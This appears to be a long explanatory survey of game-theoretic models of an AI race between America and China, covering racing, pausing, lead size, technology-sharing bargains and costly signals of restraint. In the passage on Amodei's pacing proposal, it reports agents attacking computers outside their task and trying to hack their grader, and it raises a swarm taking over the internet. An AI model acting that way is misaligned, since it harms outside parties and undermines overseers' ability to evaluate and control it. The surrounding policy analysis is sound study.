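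Suppose each hurried programme has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 1,000. The expected loss is then 30 with one racer and about 59 with two. When B is 20, a state facing a racer can expect about 1 if it races and 10 if it stays cautious, so caution is the best reply. When B is −100, it can expect about −59 if it races and −80 if it stays cautious, so racing is still better. If the second racer added more than 50 to the expected loss, caution would be the best reply in that case too, and the game would become Chicken, in which each state wants to race only if the other does not.

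However, the two programmes may not carry separate risks. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, assumes that the first superintelligence can prevent or defeat any later one, so a losing state's unsafe AI could not cause a catastrophe. The post's author accepts that if it could, restraint might become the best choice whatever the rival did.

The size of the winner's advantage complicates the arguments both for and against racing. If the winner gains complete dominance, each side has much more to fear from coming second, but the winner can shut down the loser's dangerous project. If the advantage is smaller, coming second is less frightening, but both dangerous projects may keep running. The conditions that make racing look necessary therefore tend to reduce the extra danger of joining the race, at least the part that comes from having a second AI.

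A second racer can also make the first one careless about safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first weakens developers' incentives for safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pressure on players who were losing. Unsafe development earned more points in every round, whatever the other player did, but it also added to the risk of disaster. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they did worse once the risk exceeded about 13%. Each player's unsafe development endangered only their own winnings. A danger that they would face even if they developed safely would presumably restrain them even less.

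Whether this pressure favours caution depends on how the rival would react. A state that drops back may make everyone somewhat safer if its rival is cutting corners because somebody is close behind, but not if the rival is already going as fast as it can. If American companies are mainly racing one another, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke believe, Chinese restraint might not slow them much.

### When winning is worth little

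A state benefits from coming first only if it can control what it builds. In the example where B is −100, a state gains 50 by matching a racer if the winner is sure to keep control. If the winner has a 90% chance of losing control, the gain shrinks to 5, because coming first rather than second matters only in the other 10% of cases.

A high risk of losing control therefore isn't enough to make caution the best reply, since a state that holds back would suffer the same catastrophe if its rival lost control. But a high risk leaves so little to gain from racing that a small increase in it can make caution better. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, a second racer would have to raise an already high risk by only half a percentage point for caution to be better, compared with about five points if the winner were almost sure to keep control.

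Winning could be worth less than expected even if the AI obeyed. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overpower rival armies would give the few people who ran it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. A coup would be much easier, and a race would leave little time to build safeguards. This lowers the value of A for an American who wants to race to protect democracy, though it may not for the people who expect to run the AI.

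Racing may also improve a state's chances less than its supporters expect. Abraham and colleagues mention that a hurried programme could have minor accidents, provoke a public backlash and lose time. If a cautious state still had a 45% chance of beating a racer, instead of 25%, racing would be worth only 10 to it in the example where B is −100. Joining the race would then be a mistake if it added 29 to the danger, even with the state's independence at stake.

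### When rivals can see each other stop

Single-round calculations treat the rival's choice as fixed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two companies that keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and the risk depends only on the more advanced company's technology. A company just behind the leader adds no danger, but the shared risk still affects its decision because stopping may persuade its rival to stop too.

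If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the time the yearly risk of disaster equals the rate at which a company could raise its profits by continuing alone. For example, if continuing alone would raise profits by 5% a year, a company may continue while the risk is 3%. Once the risk reaches 5%, a company that stops can expect its rival to stop too, because the rival would gain nothing by continuing.

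This result requires both quick information and trust. If news that a company has stopped travels too slowly, both companies may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Better information can also do harm, because a company that could quickly detect that its rival had stopped might wait for the rival to stop first.

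In a related model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of that research. The companies race if the risk is low and keep to a safer pace, without outside enforcement, if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

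The yearly risk of disaster from racing may have to be very high before two companies do better by slowing down together. Suppose that risk is constant, racing would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year, and safety research can support only half that speed. If the companies are equally advanced, the risk must then exceed 10%. The companies in the model care only about profits, so a government that also valued its citizens' lives should be willing to slow down at a much lower risk.

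Fudenberg and Koh suggest that both models might apply to America and China. A company that comes second in these models still earns a profit, so it has something to lose in a disaster. But a government that considers subjugation almost as bad as extinction has much less to lose by continuing, which could weaken the comparison.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is a coordination game with an unusually large reward for mutual restraint. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They make the reward for mutual restraint so large because they expect a race to risk war, loss of control and the end of democratic government.

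With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In the RAND example with B at 20, that chance must be more than two in three. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states can cooperate without perfect verification. Their reasoning is sound, but how much trust the states need depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

Some leaders of AI companies describe their own race similarly. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

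*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and AI with the wrong goals as a future one. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But this formula leaves out the harm from losing control of AI, which makes racing the better choice by assumption. The argument about timing is stronger, since governments often neglect distant dangers, but it is weaker if a single leap to superintelligence would bring both dangers at once.

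Restraint in the post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* differs from caution in the RAND model, because if both states hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and so neither comes second. A state then gains by racing against a restrained rival only if the chance of winning times its value exceeds the chance of catastrophe times its harm. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable once the risk of losing control passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

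How bad second place is doesn't affect these thresholds. An agreement to develop AGI carefully can collapse if governments start to fear second place, because one of them will still come second. An agreement not to build superintelligence avoids that problem while both states keep it, but if one breaks it, racing is again the other's best reply.

### Whether this is an arms race at all

Katja Grace, who writes for the AI Impacts blog, doubts that racing is wise even for a selfish state. In a 2023 essay for Time, she pointed out that the AI itself could win an AI race. She reported that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers in her survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI far more capable than today's would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. If those researchers are right, and a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, the LessWrong post's condition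 for stable restraint is met.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) adds that people can race without a good reason. She imagines cities hurrying to pull huge wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that sees its neighbours doing this learns what they believe about the horses, but nothing about what is inside.

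This is a fair warning that a rival's haste does not prove that haste is wise, but the comparison may make holding back look safer than it is. A city can avoid the soldiers by leaving its horse outside, but a state that holds back could still suffer if its rival lost control of a superintelligence.

Grace's earlier comparison in Time fits a shared danger better. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. One person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway. His reasoning is an example of Tan's saviour premium. It is foolish for a second person to sprint if the extra weight could break the ice, but staying still offers little protection if the first sprinter is heavy enough to break it alone.

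### The fear of a secret project

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates whom the LessWrong post quotes, thinks restraint fails because a rival could cheat in secret. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so its enemy can build some too and threaten to retaliate. Ash thinks building a superintelligence is the same as using it. If a rival secretly built one and kept it under control, a state that had held back would be unable to respond, and he writes that "they win and you lose." He concludes that deterrence can't work unless the chance of catastrophe is well over 50%.

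The post's thresholds show that the figure could be much lower, but they answer only half of his objection. They show that a state should hold back if it knows its rival is holding back, but not how it should act when it is unsure.

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth −100, catastrophe is worth −900, and a racer has a 20% chance of losing control. If both states race, each is equally likely to win. A state should then hold back if it is more than about 44% sure that its rival is not building a superintelligence. If losing is worth −500, it needs to be about 71% sure. Both cases are coordination games, so the post is right that fear of losing doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma. But a state that fears losing more needs to be surer that its rival is holding back.

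Katzke and Futerman think a secret project is unlikely to stay secret, because current methods require huge data centres and a rival could also watch the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers. They acknowledge that this could change if developers could spread training across many sites or get the same results with far less computing power. A rival that can see a data centre might still not know how capable its AI has become. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a delay between building a new AI and revealing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a side that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

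## How the size of the lead changes who races

In the RAND model, two equal states have the same reasons to race, but their reasons differ if one is ahead. The leader may win even if it is careful, while the laggard may have little chance unless it takes risks.

### The first model of an uneven race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman introduced this approach in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams compete to build the first superintelligence. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will stay under control if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's AI escapes control, every team gets 0. If it stays under control, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing to the winner.

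Suppose two states know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the laggard can win only by going below 0.2, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the laggard has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the laggard would cut its own safety and win.

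The leader's best level of safety is therefore the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, this gives a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the gap would cut the chance to 20%, while doubling enmity would raise it to 80%. With no gap, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that, on average, the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If two states know they are level, each knows that a slight cut in safety will win the race. If neither knows who is ahead, the same cut only slightly changes the chances of the state that makes it. In *Racing to Ruin*, getting information quickly can help rivals stop because they can react to each other, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once.

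### Two thresholds for each state

A state with an enmity of 1 considers defeat as bad as disaster, and nothing in Armstrong's model can be worse. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel of the Belgian university KU Leuven and six colleagues let a disaster be much worse than defeat. They also replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, which they consider closer to how governments decide. Four quantities describe the contest:

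- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead, counting such things as computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 2 means a loss twice as large as that gain.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result harder to predict. When it is small, the more capable state almost always wins.

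Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas one state always wins, so σ works more like luck.

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a judgement based on surveys. In one set of results, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%.

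A state that pauses takes no such risk, but it can still win. "Pausing" here means stopping long enough to make the AI safe. Against a racing rival, it puts a state at the same disadvantage as losing 0.15 of capability would. A permanent ban would put it at a far greater disadvantage.

Each state has two thresholds for C. At the lower one, it pauses if its rival pauses too. At the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. If p is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B is 0.15 divided by σ, the conditions are:

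- Pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × (1 − p) − 1
- Pause even if the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × (1 − p) − 1

The leader's p is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>), and the laggard's p is 1 minus that. Both thresholds fall as p rises, because a state that will probably win anyway gains little from extra speed and risks its own victory by racing.

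The thresholds produce four possible outcomes. Both states pause if the cost is high enough, and both race if it is low enough. At costs in between, the outcome may depend on whether the states trust each other, as in any coordination game, or the leader may pause while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

### One case worked through

In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) and a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning and the laggard 12% if both states make the same choice. B is 1.5.

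The leader's lower threshold is (1 ÷ 0.15) × 0.777 × 0.119 − 1, or about −0.4. Since C can't be negative, the leader always pauses if the laggard does. The leader's higher threshold is (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × 3.48 × 0.119 − 1, or about 1.4. For the laggard, the last multiplier is 0.881 instead of 0.119, which gives thresholds of about 3.6 and 16.4.

If C is 2, the leader therefore pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. The payoffs show why.

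| Situation | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Leader races, laggard pauses | 0.53 | −0.26 |

If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. A risky win is worth 0.55 (an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of losing 2), while a safe win is worth 1, but a 38% chance of 0.55 is still better than a 12% chance of 1. The leader could restore its own chance to 88% by racing too. It would then face the 15% danger whoever won, instead of only when the laggard won, so it prefers to stay cautious and accept a higher chance of defeat.

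The overall chance of catastrophe is 38% of 15%, or about 6%. If both raced, it would be 15%.

### Why a small lead can be worse than none

Changing only the gap in this example gives the following thresholds. "Any" means that the leader pauses however small the cost is.

| Gap | Leader's thresholds | Laggard's thresholds | Outcome if C is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 | Trust decides |
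| 0.1 | 0.4 and 4.3 | 2.8 and 13.4 | Both race |
| 0.2 | any and 1.4 | 3.6 and 16.4 | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 0.3 | any and any | 3.9 and 17.8 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

When the states are level, they can agree to pause if they trust each other. With a gap of 0.1, they no longer can. The laggard has only a 27% chance of winning a careful contest, so it races, and the leader is not far enough ahead to stay careful in response. Roussel and colleagues write that mutual racing dominates near parity. In their formulas, however, the cost of catastrophe at which both states may still race is highest, about 3.1, when the gap is roughly 0.13.

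A clear lead helps both governments pause if they fear catastrophe more. When C is 5, governments that are level still have to trust each other to pause, but with a gap of 0.1 or more, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard knows this and pauses too, so neither has to trust the other.

The laggard's choice also depends on W, how much the winner gets. At a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the laggard pauses once W falls below about 0.66. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies this to American politics. When Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", he is in effect setting W to its maximum, which leaves the least room for restraint.

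More uncertainty also discourages racing. If σ doubles to 0.2, the laggard's lower threshold drops from 3.6 to 1.6 and both states pause, because extra speed gives less of an advantage.

The results depend on some strong assumptions. The model uses the same 15% for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings. If both were 7.5%, the laggard's lower threshold at a gap of 0.2 would rise to 5.2, so a somewhat safer way of racing could make a pause harder to achieve. The model also assumes that the two governments agree on C, choose only once and never attack each other. It therefore leaves out sabotage, which a laggard with a 12% chance of winning might consider.

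### Paying the laggard in knowledge

If the laggard would race while the leader pauses, the leader might do better to offer it something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

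In their model, both states can do research in every period. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period, while the other state suffers a loss. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to arrive first, and the laggard gets technology without paying for the research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting and it passes on only what it has already tested.

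In one numerical example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative. A laggard would then win an open race about 35% of the time if it were one discovery behind, 24% if it were two behind, and 17% if it were three behind.

The bargain works only when the gap is two. At a gap of one, the laggard's chance of winning is good enough that it prefers to race. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers not to share its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

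The effect appears when ordinary AI is valuable enough that the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is, but not so valuable that no bargain holds, whatever the size of the lead. If ordinary AI is worth little, a distant laggard gives up without being paid. AI already earns companies a great deal of money, so China is unlikely to give up unprompted.

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach, the opposite of what happens in most models of the race. In the example, the loser suffers a loss of 4 per period. If that loss fell to 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would no longer fear defeat enough to share anything.

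Paying the laggard not to race may fail where sharing technology with it would work. If the leader paid in cash, the gap would keep growing until the laggard was too far behind to race, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing earlier. The leader foresees that too, so the deal never begins. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to carry out its threat to race.

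Stafford and Trager also test what happens if states can cheat in secret. A laggard that does hidden research risks being exposed by an accident, and it may decide that the technology it already receives is worth more than a small chance of winning. The leader could hide its discoveries, so in this version it shares some technology on a fixed schedule. This arrangement is fragile because an unlucky leader may have nothing to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

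The historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, America and the Soviet Union had agreed that no further countries should get nuclear weapons. Several countries that could soon have built them objected to giving up that option for nothing. The superpowers then revised the draft, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

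Historians disagree about how much the promise mattered, and some evidence suggests that civilian nuclear help makes countries more likely to seek a bomb. A bigger weakness in the comparison with superintelligence is that the laggard's protection under the bargain is its threat to start racing again, which is worthless once the leader has won. A Chinese government that expected American superintelligence to end its independence would be giving up its only protection for a few years of free technology. The bargain also works only if a decisive breakthrough is fairly unlikely in any given period, so it would suit a long contest better than one that AI-driven research might settle within a year.

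Root's games for RAND give further reason for doubt. The first is a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which America and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Restraint becomes possible only when he adds accumulating dangers at the end. Repetition thus worsens the rivalry in Root's games, but it made caution easier to sustain in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

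### A leader that slows down alone

The most prominent proposal for a cautious leader comes from Amodei (2026), who heads a company at the front of the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task at the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

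The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has committed to this already.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance.

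Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, but he does not want companies to stop training models.

If democracies slow down alone, they can gain only as much time as their lead before they fall behind. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that if they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Suppose America is seven months ahead and then works at half speed while China keeps its old pace. After 14 months the two are level, and America has gained seven months for safety work. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, it would need a lead that long, which is more than most estimates of the present gap.

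This is why he also wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists some ways to do this, including refusing to sell China advanced chips, stopping chip smugglers and preventing unauthorised distillation. Anthropic has argued that America and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they cut off smuggled chips and distillation. It also expects such a lead to help safety talks with Chinese experts.

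The New Indian Express calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because the essay assumes that the laggard won't stop. The newspaper rightly objects that in Roussel's model a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. In the worked example, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 even makes the laggard slightly harder to restrain, since its lower threshold rises from 3.6 to 3.9. But the wider gap also cuts the laggard's chance of beating a cautious leader from 38% to 18%, and the chance of catastrophe from about 6% to 3%. Fewer chips therefore wouldn't persuade China to pause, but they could reduce the risk of catastrophe if it kept racing.

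### Whether slowing hands over the lead

Many American politicians and commentators think any slowdown would do too much harm. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Leavy (2026) objects more bluntly in the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei sympathizes with this objection. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview about American AI safety laws, he called the argument that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct".

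ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the objection's assumption that China would keep its speed if America slowed down. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. They learn from American models by distillation, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

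If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change. But the delay would not slow progress inside American companies, so it would do little about the danger that most worries Amodei.

The evidence for these estimates is thin, and companies are already trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early results suggest its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Following also becomes less useful as the follower catches up. China would have to overtake by its own efforts, with far fewer chips.

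A second reply comes from Parrack (2026), who argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's advantage in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one, matters more than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, as these figures imply, the American company could move half its research chips to safety work and its research would still be about 1.3 times as fast as its rival's.

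A careful pace might also lose less time than it appears to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower schedule would give companies time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, China could erase much of the lead overnight by stealing them.

His case is weaker if China pools its chips and America does not. He estimates that four Chinese companies working together would have slightly more computing power than the American company. His case also depends on export controls, because a leader that plans to slow down while its rival lacks chips has to be confident that the shortage will last longer than the slowdown.

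So "every month counts" does not seem to justify never slowing down, though it is a better reason not to slow down for long without checking what the laggard is doing.

### Whether a larger lead would alarm the laggard

Amodei wants America to have a large lead so that it can be careful, but China would notice the lead before any caution. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act is running out. It cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which suggested that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects if they believed that AGI was near.

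Bauschard agrees that America can't simply abandon AI while China continues, and he wants it to match specific Chinese capabilities, such as drones or cyberweapons. But he complains that Amodei never explains how a lead on a leaderboard becomes military domination. Amodei does name one route, through the Chinese drones he fears, but drones also need factories, minerals and trained units, and China is strong in manufacturing.

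The order of events makes the problem worse. If America's lead grew from seven months to 24, power would shift against China before the promised restraint began, and by then China could no longer do much to enforce it. This is the commitment problem in Powell's model, and a similar order of steps was an obstacle to the Baruch Plan.

Official Chinese reactions suggest that the reassuring half of the message did not get through. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times as saying that the proposal was meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Beijing could also respond with measures well short of an attack. NDTV points out that China could restrict exports of rare earths, metals that America needs for precision-guided missiles and drones, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

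Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic hopes that by staying at the frontier it can lead others to adopt better safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this also encourages its competitors to race to superintelligence.

In both Armstrong's model and Roussel's, a thin lead is dangerous too, because the leader has no room to be careful. These objections therefore don't show that America should let its lead disappear. But neither model includes an attack by the laggard, so both may understate the danger of a large lead. How much they understate it depends on whether China believes that America will use the lead to slow down. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could clearly say how large a lead would be enough, so Beijing can't easily tell whether America is making room for caution or trying to dominate.

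## How a leader could make its lead less threatening

A laggard has less reason to race or attack if it can trust the leader, or if a deal leaves the leader unable to destroy it. Patell and Guest focus on trust, and therefore on premise 4, the claim that a leader can't credibly promise restraint. By restraint they mean that America would leave its rivals independent even if its AI made it easy to subjugate them. They argue that America would benefit from this too, since a war with China would be extremely damaging even if America won. This is their reply to people who would call restraint an undue concession. At times during the Cold War, America designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

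### Promises that cost something

Even a leader that planned to dominate its rivals would promise restraint, to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. A costly signal attaches a loss to the promise, which may show that the leader is sincere or give it a reason to keep its word. The four kinds of signal differ in when the leader bears the loss.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
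| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI obey a published rule |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base in a country it has promised to defend |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a neutral country holds |

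Patell and Guest test these signals in a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the laggard can't tell which. Suppose an early attack by the laggard would reduce each state's payoff by 20, and an aggressive leader values domination at 100. If breaking its promise would reduce the leader's payoff by 30, domination would still be worth 70 to it, so an aggressive leader would make the promise and break it later. It would keep the promise only if the penalty were at least 100.

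A sunk cost of 10 would achieve nothing. The leader would already have spent the money by the time it could dominate, so domination would still leave it 100 better off than restraint. Paying would not signal restraint either. An aggressive leader has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would pay too. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since only a cost that depends on the leader's later behaviour can change that behaviour.

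### Why promises lose their force

Penalties that look large today may look trivial to a state with superintelligence, an obstacle Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose a leader deposits assets worth a tenth of its yearly output with a neutral country. If AI then makes its economy ten times as large, the deposit is worth only 1% of a year's output.

A damaged reputation may not hurt such a state much either. Voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to a rival if they thought they had gained from it, and foreign governments can do little to punish a state that no longer needs them. The state would probably still lose something by breaking its promise, because it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling one that resents it.

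The other obstacle is that intentions change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A new government may be more aggressive, or the current one may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. If no penalty is large enough to restrain an aggressive government, the laggard in the game should wait only if the chance of the leader becoming aggressive is no higher than the laggard's loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If those losses are 20 and 100, the limit is 20%. If the laggard put the chance at 6% each year, the cumulative chance would pass that limit in the fourth year.

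A short promise of restraint is therefore easier to believe than a long one, and it may be enough. Patell and Guest point out that restraint has to last only until the strategic situation changes, for example because the laggard catches up.

The laggard's other doubts also give it less reason to attack. With the starting estimates in the earlier example, China saw only a 6% chance that America would get a decisive advantage and use it to end China's independence. That is well below the 20% threshold for attacking, so China would have no reason to attack even without new promises. If it expected superintelligence soon, the figure rose to 26%. Measures that halved its estimate of the likelihood of American aggression would lower the danger to about 13%, which could prevent a war without persuading China that America was harmless.

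### Writing sovereignty into AI

A leader could also try to give up the option of dominating other countries. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader could build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against another country, whoever gives the order. Removing the abilities would be difficult because they may arise from general skill in science and software.

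America has already promised, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China, to respect other countries' sovereignty. Its AI companies could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to refuse requests that violate it. The government could then publish rules on who may use a version without this restriction, and audit every case in which somebody removes it.

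China would have to check several things before it could rely on this:

- **The model obeys the rule.** Chinese examiners could question it in a supervised room, without taking a copy.
- **The army uses the same model.** Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The examiners could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the version in use.
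- **No other powerful model exists.** One secret model without the rule would defeat the whole arrangement.
- **Later models keep the rule.** An obedient model might still help to build a disobedient successor.

Even the easiest of these checks has limits. If the model refused 3,000 varied requests for help with an attack, the examiners could be about 95% sure that fewer than one such request in 1,000 would succeed. But at a rate of one in 1,000, an army that rephrased its request 10,000 times would succeed about ten times.

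The rule is also weak because it can be read in different ways. America would want its AI to help with defence, and governments often describe attacks as defensive. America partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as the defence of another country, and Patell and Guest note that a leader could justify ending a rival's independence in the same way. The AI might also invent a material or an engine for peaceful use that people then built into weapons.

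A permanent guarantee could itself be dangerous. To make every future model keep the rule, developers would have to build AI that resists changes to its goals, and they may need to change those goals to prevent a loss of control. A rule that people can still edit is safer in this respect but reassures a rival less. For now, writing sovereignty into specifications would be an easy way to signal American intentions, but it would weaken premise 4 only slightly.

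### Collateral, locks and laws

Collateral works better if the leader can't outgrow it. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which America could keep in large numbers in a country it doesn't control and use remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. America would never need to get the chips back, so it couldn't wait for their return before attacking. But it could build more at home, or try to recover the others by force. To recover them, it would have to strike its rival and the host country at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

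Another idea is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its computer has to determine whether an attack has taken place, but the owner might fake one to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that shuts down when it enters the rival's airspace is simpler because it only has to determine its location. Such locks would reassure the rival only if they covered most of the leader's arsenal and the leader had no unlocked weapons in reserve.

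A leader could also arrange an automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to its military data centres if it strikes first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a false alarm could trigger the switch and disarm a country that had done nothing wrong. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that America would accept measures this drastic today.

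Congress could take the more ordinary step of requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. The law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict partly as combat lasting more than a week and involving members of the armed forces, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Congress could also require fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI, although a new law about such weapons might convince China that they were coming.

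### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Other measures are meant to keep a laggard from attacking even if it is afraid. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts them into three strategies. Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, punishment makes the consequences worse for the attacker, and reassurance makes peace more attractive.

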